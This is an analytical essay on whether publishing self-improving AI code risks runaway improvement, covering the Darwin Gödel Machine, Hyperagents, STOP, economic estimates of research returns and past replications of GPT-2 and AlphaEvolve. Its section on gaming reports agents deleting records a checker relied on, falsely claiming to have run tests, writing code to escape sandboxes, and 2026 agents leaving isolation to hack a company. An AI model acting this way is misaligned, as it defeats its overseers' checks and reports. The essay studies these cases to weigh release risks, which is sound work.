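The best evidence that the improver itself improved comes from a transfer experiment in *Hyperagents*. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper-review and robot runs, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a program that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The resulting graders agreed with human experts on 63.0% of solutions, while the original meta agent's graders scored zero. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 62.0 points, compared with 10.0 for transferring only the task agent. The older system's agents did not transfer this ability, even after being adapted by hand.

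The meta agents seem to have learned mostly to keep records. One had added code that logged every version's score and checked whether recent versions were improving. Another feature was a memory for conclusions and plans. One entry recorded that the last change to the paper reviewer had over-corrected and left it accepting 94% of papers, and the next described a fix. These habits would help with almost any task, which probably explains why they transferred.

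Earlier experience helped the hyperagents produce a good grader sooner, but there is little sign that it helped them produce a better one. When they went on changing themselves for 200 rounds on the grading task, those with earlier experience reached 64.0% and those without it reached 61.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experienced hyperagents gained little from the additional rounds, since frozen meta agents had already reached 63.0% in 50 rounds.

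### The same code with a better model

The Self-Taught Optimizer provides the most direct evidence on whether a better model makes self-modification work better, because its full loop ran with three different models. The loop appeared useless with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, but not with GPT-4.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a different kind of evidence. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the search with stronger models, but they did swap the models in the finished agents, on Polyglot as well as on SWE-bench:

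| Benchmark and model | First agent | Best agent found | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used for the tests) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

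On SWE-bench, the scaffold of the agent found by the search helped more with the newer Claude model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised that agent's score by 9.5 points over its predecessor but did not improve the first agent's score. Someone comparing the models only in the first agent's simple scaffold would have missed the newer model's advantage.

On Polyglot, by contrast, the scaffold helped o3-mini a lot but the Claude models hardly at all. Changing the model in the first agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score to 32.0%, slightly above what the agent reached with o3-mini after 80 rounds of self-modification. Zhang and colleagues conclude from both sets of results that their improvements carry over between models, which is generous given that the Claude models gained little more than one point on Polyglot.

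A better model can therefore make a published scaffold much more powerful or nearly redundant. Zhang and colleagues note that newer models need less scaffolding on current coding benchmarks, though they expect tools such as external memory to remain necessary for harder work. The SWE-bench result matters most for deciding whether to publish, because the risk depends on the best combination of model and scaffold that anyone will find. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also shows that a cheap model can do the search before an expensive model runs the scaffold it finds. The high price of frontier models is therefore less of an obstacle to misuse than it would be if the whole search had to run on them.

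These experiments don't show how much faster the full loop would improve with a much stronger model. A better model should make better changes, but it also starts from a higher score, with less left to gain. The Self-Taught Optimizer compared only three models, all from 2023 or earlier, on a small puzzle. Its results do show that switching models can change a self-modifying program's effect from harmful to helpful, even when the published code stays the same. A safety test of such code is therefore valid only for the models used in the test.

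### Gaming, precautions and reasons for release

All three projects that published detailed safety discussions had to deal with actual or possible cases of programs that raised their scores at the expense of what the scores were meant to measure. Zelikman and colleagues found that when they didn't strictly enforce limits on computation, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected them. In another case, a program returned its answers in an unexpected shape, and the scoring code credited it with an accuracy of more than 1,000%. That error was obvious, but a similar one that raised a score from 60% to 70% might well go unnoticed.

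"Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP): Recursively Self-Improving Code Generation" reports a search of 10,000 candidate improvers from each of two models for signs of code that would run outside the sandbox. Such signs appeared in 0.42% of candidates from GPT-4, the more capable model, and 0.12% of those from GPT-3.5. An explicit warning didn't reduce either rate. The models' comments gave reasons such as efficiency and mentioned nothing malicious. These rates are low, but a long search generates many candidates and keeps those that score well, so it could keep one that bypasses the sandbox.

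The Darwin Gödel Machine cheated most clearly in a side experiment. Its base model sometimes reported running tests that it hadn't run, and Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this fault. One line of agents made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications without fixing the fault. It removed the records that the checking program relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. This shortcut resembled that of the Eurisko heuristic that credited itself with other heuristics' discoveries. Hiding the checking code from agents made such cheating less common but did not stop this agent.

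*Hyperagents* kept the final test tasks, the scoring code and the selection code away from its agents, but acknowledges that an agent could still game the tasks it trained on. It ran the agents in containers with no general internet access, limited their time, memory and computation, and published logs of every prompt, code change and failure. A preliminary experiment let the system alter its own rule for choosing parents, so parts of the system that are now fixed may later become open to change. The paper also warns that such safeguards may become harder to maintain as systems grow more capable and change faster than people can check. Isolation already looks less dependable than it did in 2025, because frontier agents left their test environments on several occasions in 2026.

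Zelikman and colleagues gave several reasons in 2023 for publishing their method. It left the model unchanged, and they didn't believe its scaffolds were better than those experts built by hand, so it gave nobody a new means of misuse. They also preferred to see problems such as sandbox avoidance first with GPT-4 in a simple setting, where the problems were easy to detect, rather than with a stronger model in real use.

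The second reason has held up better than the first. People do need weak examples to study, and the figures on sandbox avoidance exist only because somebody ran the experiment. But the first reason, that the scaffolds were no better than hand-built ones, applies only to the scaffolds of 2023. By late 2025, agents from such searches matched the best officially checked human designs on at least one benchmark, so researchers publishing newer systems can't simply give the same reason.

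Zhang and colleagues judged that the benefits of releasing the Darwin Gödel Machine, including a practical demonstration of safeguards, outweighed the risks. They planned to leave out any component that gave agents elevated access to a computer and advised against running the system without a sandbox. They were confident that their own work was never unsafe, but wrote that "scaled up versions of it could be". This admission somewhat weakens the case for release, because others can scale up the published version. However, publishing the logs let outsiders see exactly how an agent had cheated.

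### What benchmark experiments leave open

Benchmark scores are a poor way to detect an intelligence explosion, because they can't go above 100% and the last tasks are usually the hardest. If the scores flatten, the system may have stopped finding improvements, or the benchmark may have no tasks left that the system can still learn from. *Hyperagents* makes a similar point to defend its small late gains, but this also means that its scores couldn't reveal acceleration if there were any.

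The runs were also short, at 80 or 200 rounds, and started from a deliberately simple agent. They mostly show how well a system can rediscover what human designers already know, and provide much less evidence about what happens after it catches up. Zhang and colleagues expected further progress to require models that reason better and more efficient use of computation.

Every system described here also kept its base model fixed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a formal limit for this case. It treats everything the agent can call on, including the base model and the feedback from tests, as one fixed resource $A$. If every step of the process is computable with access to $A$, then a single unchanging program with access to $A$ can simulate the whole history of self-modification. A fixed program with the same resource could therefore decide any question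 that the agent can decide after rewriting its own code.

The theorem is less reassuring than it may sound because it limits what is possible in principle but ignores speed, cost and the difficulty of finding the right program. A fixed program could in principle do everything the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent does, but somebody would still have to write it. The limit also stops applying once the system can change the resource, as the system in *SIA* does when it updates its weights. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) cites another system of this kind, HELIX, by Tianyu Fan and Chao Huang.

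Newer benchmarks come closer to measuring the ability that matters, which is how well an agent makes improvements. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build, modify and optimise other agents, and it freezes each finished agent before testing it on cases the builder never saw. The paper also describes AIE-Bench, a related benchmark in which one agent tries to improve another's scaffold within limits on what it may change and how many trials it gets. Tests like these could distinguish an agent that has become better at its job from one that has become better at making improvements.

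Even a good score on such a test would measure a system at only one point in its development. Let $g_t$ be the improvement that generation $t$ of a self-modifying system can produce on fresh tasks in a fixed number of rounds. Recursive self-improvement requires $g_t to rise from one generation to the next, and an explosion would require it to keep rising quickly. In its transfer experiment, *Hyperagents* measured a gain of 0 points for the original meta agent and 63 points for meta agents from finished runs. That is good evidence of a rise, but two measurements can't show whether the next rise would be larger or smaller.

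## Whether released code could start runaway improvement: models and measurements

Economists who study AI research similarly ask whether, across the whole field, each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Much of their debate is about the returns to research effort, or $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing.

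A released program could start an intelligence explosion only if its improvements fed back into AI research strongly enough to sustain further improvement. Whoever ran it would also need enough computing power to make substantial progress before everyone else did.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of computers stays fixed. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the amount of research those computers can do. With $r$ at 0.5, the extra research produces half a doubling, which produces a quarter of a doubling, and so on:

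$$1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.5} = 2.$$

The initial doubling leads to two doublings in total, and then the feedback ends. In fuller models, progress continues but keeps slowing, because the AI systems would keep working. With $r$ at 1.2, the steps are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73 doublings, and growth feeds itself until something else stops it. Software can't improve forever, so *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes the distance to software's limits in its model.

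If $r$ is below 1, machines that can design better machines wouldn't cause an explosion, even if they did all the research. Good took it for granted that such machines would cause one.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year and research staff growth at about 2.4-fold, which gives an $r$ of 1.07.

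Other estimates are on both sides of 1. Erdil and colleagues (2024) got 0.83 for computer chess, and Davidson and Houlden got 1.2 for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, got 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Eth and Davidson, in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, gave a range of 1 to 4. The uncertainty is large, and of the central estimates, only the one for language models has a range entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill say the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realise. One weakness is that counting a laboratory's staff leaves out what the laboratory learned from other people's publications.

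Small differences in $r$ matter a great deal. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if $r$ stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

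Tadepalli objects that a single $r$ lets quantity replace quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do. In his model, an explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace of research if only efficiency improves. Capability gains alone spread the same computers over more tasks without increasing the number of automated researchers.

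Tadepalli estimates the return for capability at 3.45, well above the required 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. He warns that this isn't a probability, because the ranges only span the evidence. It is more informative to group the simulations by how fast efficiency grew. None of the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that growth rate differ by a factor of about ten.

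A released scaffold could contribute to runaway improvement by letting an AI model do research tasks it couldn't do before, or by getting the same work out of fewer calls to the AI model. In Tadepalli's model, a scaffold that kept doing only one of these would not be enough for runaway improvement.

### The need for experiments

Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs the automated researchers, but real researchers also use a lot of computing power to test ideas. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and nearly all the rest went to experiments.

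Limited computing for experiments lowers the effect of adding researchers. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers and on computing, and both have been growing at the same rate. If the number of researchers then grows but computing doesn't, each doubling of researchers is only half a doubling of research effort. An $r$ of 1.2 becomes 0.6, so the feedback dies out. Even the estimate of 1.89 for language models falls to just under 1.

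The limit is stricter if researchers and computers are poor substitutes for each other. Economists often combine two inputs with the formula

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2} K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $L$ is research labour, $K$ is computing for experiments, $Y$ is the pace of progress, and a negative $\rho$ means that neither input can fully replace the other. As $L$ grows without limit, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to nothing and $Y$ approaches $2^{-1/\rho}K$. With $\rho$ at −0.2, that is 32 times the original pace if $L$ and $K$ both start at 1. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the same result, about 30-fold, for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. With $\rho$ at −1, the limit is only twofold.

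A 30-fold speed-up would still fit a year of progress into twelve days, so such a limit is not necessarily reassuring. The formula may also set the limit too low, because the ratio of researchers to computers has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour replaces computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour replaced computing fairly well in their basic model, but not when they allowed for the growing size of the best AI models, which makes a full-scale experiment more expensive every year. The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, as Chan and colleagues point out, but such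 experiments may reveal little about the largest ones.

### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of the software adds about 4.5 points to the index, or 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm. Let $\varepsilon$ be the proportional increase in research output that comes from one more point. The feedback sustains itself if

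$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1.$$

They take $r$ to be 1, so $\varepsilon$ has to be more than about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research output by more than about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. In a wider survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

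The threshold is uncertain too. An $r$ of 1 is based on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times. The higher estimate would raise $r$ to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so at 9% a point the feedback would already sustain itself. This result requires both a high estimate of software progress and the most generous self-report, so their conclusion that the feedback doesn't yet sustain itself is probably right. They also think the feedback is getting stronger, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Chan and colleagues likewise say that the threshold has not been reached but is likely getting closer. However, they cite the same calculation, so this is not independent support.

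Feedback that passed the threshold might later fall below it. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one free would halve the total cost, and then progress would stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making code run faster, and less with new model designs. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but can reach only the low fruit. Programs that rewrite their own code and keep whatever scores better on a benchmark seem particularly likely to be limited in this way.

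### What laboratories and outsiders have measured

Anthropic divided its work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reports that the share of this work Claude completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August.

That is a remarkable increase in a few months, but doing 26% of the work does not necessarily mean a large speed-up. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and at no cost, and people did the rest as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Tadepalli's model also lets people move to the remaining tasks and lets some tasks partly make up for others. With his usual settings, it gives an upper limit of about 2.2 times at 26%. Neither figure includes the help that people get from Claude with the other 74%. Human review of code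 has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that its researchers find the models useful, but not how much the models speed up research. Chan and colleagues describe AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady. If AI had already made research several times faster, we would expect new models' capabilities to have improved at least somewhat faster too, unless the research problems were getting harder at the same rate.

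All these figures come from companies measuring themselves. Anthropic published totals but not its list of tasks or the rating for each one, so outsiders can't check whether the 26% is mostly routine work. The companies also have reasons to sound impressive to investors and perhaps to sound harmless to regulators, so it is hard to know whether the figures are too high or too low.

Outsiders have run at least one test, and it used published code. The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, with each contributor building on the last one's code. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the contest to compare AI agents with people. The human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that a further 1% took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It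 then gave six AI models a recent version of the code and up to $10,000 each. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4%, but the agents made only small contributions.

This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether AI agents can start runaway improvement from public AI training code. The agents did not start it, but they were working on code that people had already optimised heavily, and stronger models have come out since.

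### What a hobbyist, a university and a laboratory could do

An $r$ above 1 doesn't determine how long an explosion would take. In models like Tadepalli's, once AI does all the research, the growth rate at a given level of software is proportional to $Z^{\lambda}$, where $Z$ is the amount of computing and $\lambda$ is at most 1. The exponent $\lambda$ is lower if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts.

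A hobbyist with a good graphics card has perhaps a millionth of the computing power of a leading laboratory. If the laboratory needs six months to double the efficiency of its software, the hobbyist needs half a million years with $\lambda$ at 1, or 500 years with $\lambda$ at 0.5. A university with a thousand times the hobbyist's computing power needs 500 years with $\lambda$ at 1, or about 16 years with $\lambda$ at 0.5. By then, other people's software would have overtaken theirs many times.

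Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can match top researchers at today's running costs, a leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. On the same assumptions, the university could run thousands, about as many as the leading companies now employ. This would be a big change for a university, but running them would leave very few computers for experiments.

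People can also rent computing power, but the price will keep them from renting much. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents reached about $600 a day by late August 2026. At that rate, one researcher's agents would cost more than $200,000 a year.

A program that broke into other people's computers would not be limited to its owner's, and this is now plausible. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation coordinated with one another, got onto the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Those agents ran on a leading laboratory's models and computers, whereas a hobbyist's would usually run on weaker open models or on a paid service whose operator could cut them off. Still, an agent good enough at hacking could make the calculation above irrelevant, and its hacking skill would matter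 much more than any ability to rewrite itself.

The other exception is a new kind of AI that needs far less computing. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that this kind of AI will emerge suddenly, based on a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has discovered yet, and cites the human brain as proof that it is possible. If this is right, estimates of $r$ from past progress are little help, because they describe improvements to the present kind of AI. Publishing a few pages that describe the new design might then be catastrophic, since a hobbyist's computer could be enough. The brain shows that general intelligence can run on about as much power as a light bulb, but not that the design is simple or that anyone is close to finding it. The scaffolds that researchers have published so far are not designs of this kind.

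### Who gains most from a published algorithm

An algorithm that makes every computer 10% more productive gives everyone the same percentage gain, but whoever has the most computers gains far more in absolute terms. Many algorithms also give larger percentage gains to those with more computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that algorithmic progress made training about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for frontier models. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8 times for small models and 98 times for the largest.

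They illustrate the extreme case with a formula for capability $C$, given algorithmic quality $A$ and training compute $T$:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T.$$

Suppose a university has a $T$ of 10, a laboratory has a $T$ of 1,000, and a publication raises $A$ from 10 to 1,000 for both. The university's capability stays at 100 because it lacks the computing power to use the better algorithm, while the laboratory's increases a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000.

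The pattern may partly reflect what researchers looked for. Companies that were buying ever more computers had reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale, and people with few computers might find different ones. Clever software can also make up for some lack of hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months, using less training compute. But DeepSeek still had much more hardware than a hobbyist would.

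So if publishing a self-improving system makes runaway improvement more likely, it will probably be because a leading laboratory reads the paper. The harm then depends on how much time the laboratory saves, which is none if it already knew the technique. A laboratory whose algorithms become three times as efficient each year would take about a month to find a 10% improvement by itself, so publishing that improvement would bring its later progress forward by a month at most.

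If the theory of Friendly AI could arrive anywhere from five years before it is needed to five years after, then by the earlier formula, losing a month lowers the chance that it arrives in time by nearly one percentage point. A 10% improvement is far too little to justify that loss. But published self-improving scaffolds probably save the leading laboratories much less than a month, because even the better ones have only matched good hand-designed agents, which the laboratories can already build.

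## What happened when code was withheld and others rebuilt it

Developers have sometimes described an AI system in public but kept its code or weights private, and other people have then rebuilt it. These episodes give some idea of how long withholding delays others. In two well-documented cases, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and released its weights in stages, and Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to evolve programs, in 2025 without releasing its code.

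### Marginal risk

A release is dangerous only insofar as it lets people do harm they couldn't otherwise do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this the marginal risk. They apply it to open models (those with widely available weights) and compare the risk of deliberate misuse with what closed models and older technology such as web search already allow.

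Their test has six steps. An assessor first names a threat and the people who might carry it out, then works out how much of that risk already exists and how well current defences deal with it. The assessor next looks for evidence that the open model adds to that risk, considers how easily people could build new defences, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk of open models differs a lot between threats. There was little for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. That judgement may no longer hold, given what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in 2026. The marginal risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people without any skill make them, and many had done so.

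Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six might be right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it. Two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what was already available. It adds that a comparison on the day of release can't settle how much harm will follow, because people can later train a model further and weaken its safeguards. The tests with newer base models showed that published scaffolds have the same problem.

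The test was designed to assess misuse. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, and Kapoor and colleagues explicitly set aside scenarios in which AI takes over. For a self-improving architecture, we have to ask more broadly what anyone, including a leading laboratory, could do after the release that they couldn't do before.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. It first released only the smallest. As Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain, OpenAI feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. Outsiders had trained full-size versions before OpenAI finished its staged release:

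| 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases the 124-million-parameter model |
| May | OpenAI releases the 355-million-parameter model |
| June | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announces a full-size replica but doesn't release it |
| August | OpenAI releases the 774-million-parameter model, and a group at Brown University releases a full-size replica |
| November | OpenAI releases the 1.5-billion-parameter model |

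Leahy was an undergraduate who had taught himself machine learning in his free time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, which he wrote as ConnorJL, he estimated that the project took 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. The expensive part was computing time, and Google's research programme gave him about a week on a machine he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's. He planned to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

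He changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In a follow-up, *Addendum*, he accepted that his model would have less impact than the original but thought it might be a "shortcut" to a more powerful one, because starting from it could save a good deal of computation. This worry is sensible and applies to many weak systems that seem harmless by themselves. However, he had already published his training code and instructions for collecting the data. Anyone with a similar machine could repeat the work, so keeping the weights private mainly stopped people who lacked the computing power.

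Two master's students with no experience in language modelling built the Brown replica with their advisers. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computation, which Google had again donated, at about $50,000. OpenAI's paper gave few details about how it had cleaned its training data, and the students wrote to its authors several times without success. So they adapted the public code of Grover, a similar model from another laboratory, and most of its settings worked without much change. The replica predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried.

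Gokaslan and colleagues released their weights partly to show how easy replication was. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting text written by such models. OpenAI's researchers agreed that this was a benefit but pointed out that a release also enables misuse and that the defences aren't perfect.

Withholding the full model therefore kept it from the general public for about six months, not the nine that OpenAI's timetable suggests. It gave less protection against capable adversaries, who would have had no reason to announce a replica of their own. AVID (2023), a public catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, concludes from the Brown replica that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done the same.

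### Did withholding GPT-2 prevent any harm?

By November the last release added very little risk. People could already download a full-size replica, and OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August. OpenAI finished the staged release anyway, to give the field a complete example of one.

The difference between the two largest versions of GPT-2 was also small. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge news stories the models had written. When the researchers picked the best samples, people found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, and stories from the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter models about 75% of the time, roughly the same as real *New York Times* articles. In a second study, which used samples that nobody had picked by hand, credibility improved less between 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters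 than between 355 million and 774 million.

Marginal risk can be misleading here, because each release lowers the apparent risk of the next. Solaiman and colleagues mention that when the company AI21 announced a text generator, it noted that the model was no larger than the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. That is a reasonable point for one company to make, but if ten developers in turn each release something only slightly better than what is already public, each can truthfully claim to have added almost nothing, and the public still ends up with something much more powerful. A fair assessment would have to consider the whole series of releases.

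While OpenAI was withholding the larger models, it monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Most of the people discussing it didn't understand the technology, and OpenAI thought media attention around the announcement had prompted them. If so, publicity about the danger drew some potential misusers' attention to GPT-2, though they don't seem to have achieved anything.

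This is good evidence about amateurs but not about governments. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and admitted that it couldn't monitor highly skilled groups well. One of its partners, a centre for the study of terrorism, did show that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing. The resulting models produced text consistent with each ideology.

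We also don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. Perhaps GPT-2 was never much use to propagandists, or perhaps the delay kept it from them while they were most interested. The first explanation seems more likely, because by November the Brown replica had been available for about three months and OpenAI had seen no significant move toward misuse. But nobody could have known this in February, so the result doesn't prove the caution was a mistake.

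A delay can help in two ways. Suppose that a release would cause harm at a rate of $h$ per month, that somebody else would publish an equivalent after $d$ months, and that defenders use the delay to lower the later rate to $h'$ for the $D$ months in which the system remains important. Withholding then prevents harm of roughly

$$hd + (h - h')D.$$

If nobody prepares, $h'$ equals $h$ and only the first part remains. For GPT-2, $d$ was about six months and $h$ was apparently close to zero.

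In May, OpenAI published a large collection of GPT-2's output so that others could build detectors, and by November its own detector could classify text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy. That test used equal numbers of human and machine texts, and the detector would be less useful on a website where machine-written posts were rare. If only one post in 1,000 came from GPT-2, a detector that was wrong 5% of the time would wrongly flag about 50 human posts for every machine-written post it caught. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to rely more on other signs, such as how fast an account posts, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

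The delay might have been more useful if the people involved could have coordinated. Before the announcement, OpenAI didn't know how soon other laboratories would produce similar models, and afterwards it mostly couldn't find out how far replication efforts had got. It concluded that "security through obscurity" would no longer work for GPT-2, because motivated people could replicate the results from what it had already described and released.

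Staged releases can also fail much sooner. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked them after 12 days. Where the main obstacle is the cost of computing, that cost falls every year. In *28th May 2024*, Willison (2024) describes code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20.

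### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is closer to the programs in this dispute, although it searches for better versions of a program it is given rather than rewriting itself. According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), it has been used to schedule work in data centres, design circuits and speed up the code for matrix multiplication, the main operation in training and running AI models. Such improvements make AI research, including research on AlphaEvolve's successors, cheaper for whoever has them.

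A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve then takes earlier programs from a database, puts them into prompts, and has language models suggest changes. It compiles and scores the results, then returns the best correct programs to the database. To avoid settling on one approach too early, it can evolve several separate populations, or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

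Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve's design in a 2025 paper but did not release the code. Several of the same researchers had already published an article in *Nature* in January 2024 on searching for programs with language models (cited in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, 2026). So anyone who wanted to copy AlphaEvolve had more than one paper to work from.

Withholding AlphaEvolve's code delayed the first public rebuild by less than three weeks. Google announced the system in May 2025. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows that a developer called codelion created the repository for the rebuild, OpenEvolve, on 15 May. On 20 May, codelion announced it in *OpenEvolve* (2025) and claimed to have reproduced two of Google's results. In *Show HN*, codelion (2025) wrote that the program followed the approach in Google's paper, and that part of the motive was to see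 whether those results could be replicated.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a paper on AlphaEvolve's mathematical results, lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as open-source systems that appeared after AlphaEvolve. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) criticizes existing systems of this type for being closed and needing thousands of attempts to find a good solution. It reports that its own system needed far fewer attempts and beat AlphaEvolve's solution to a circle-packing problem. Developers rebuilding the system had therefore begun to improve on the published design within about four months.

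*CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open-source system, makes the broadest comparison with the original AlphaEvolve. CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's results on 5 of 9 problems. It also beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 when all three had the same settings and budget. It did well at low cost with open-weight models, so a user doesn't necessarily need a commercial provider.

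The comparison with AlphaEvolve is weaker than the other two because it uses the scores Google reported. Outsiders couldn't run AlphaEvolve with the same budget, so we can't tell which system searches better. The rebuilders also knew what score to aim for, and it is easier to keep searching when someone has already proved that a better answer exists.

A rebuild that matches Google on mathematical problems might not be able to do what AlphaEvolve did inside the company. Google has the data centres, chips and private code that AlphaEvolve improved, along with the evaluators for them. Evaluators can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions, and a downloaded copy of OpenEvolve includes none of that knowledge.

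OpenEvolve let a hobbyist run an evolutionary search on any problem that a computer can score, without writing the search program. This saved a competent programmer perhaps a week, judging by how quickly codelion wrote it. A rival laboratory gained even less, because it could have written its own version from Google's paper. Releasing the rebuilt code seems to have added little risk, and most of whatever risk there was came from the paper.

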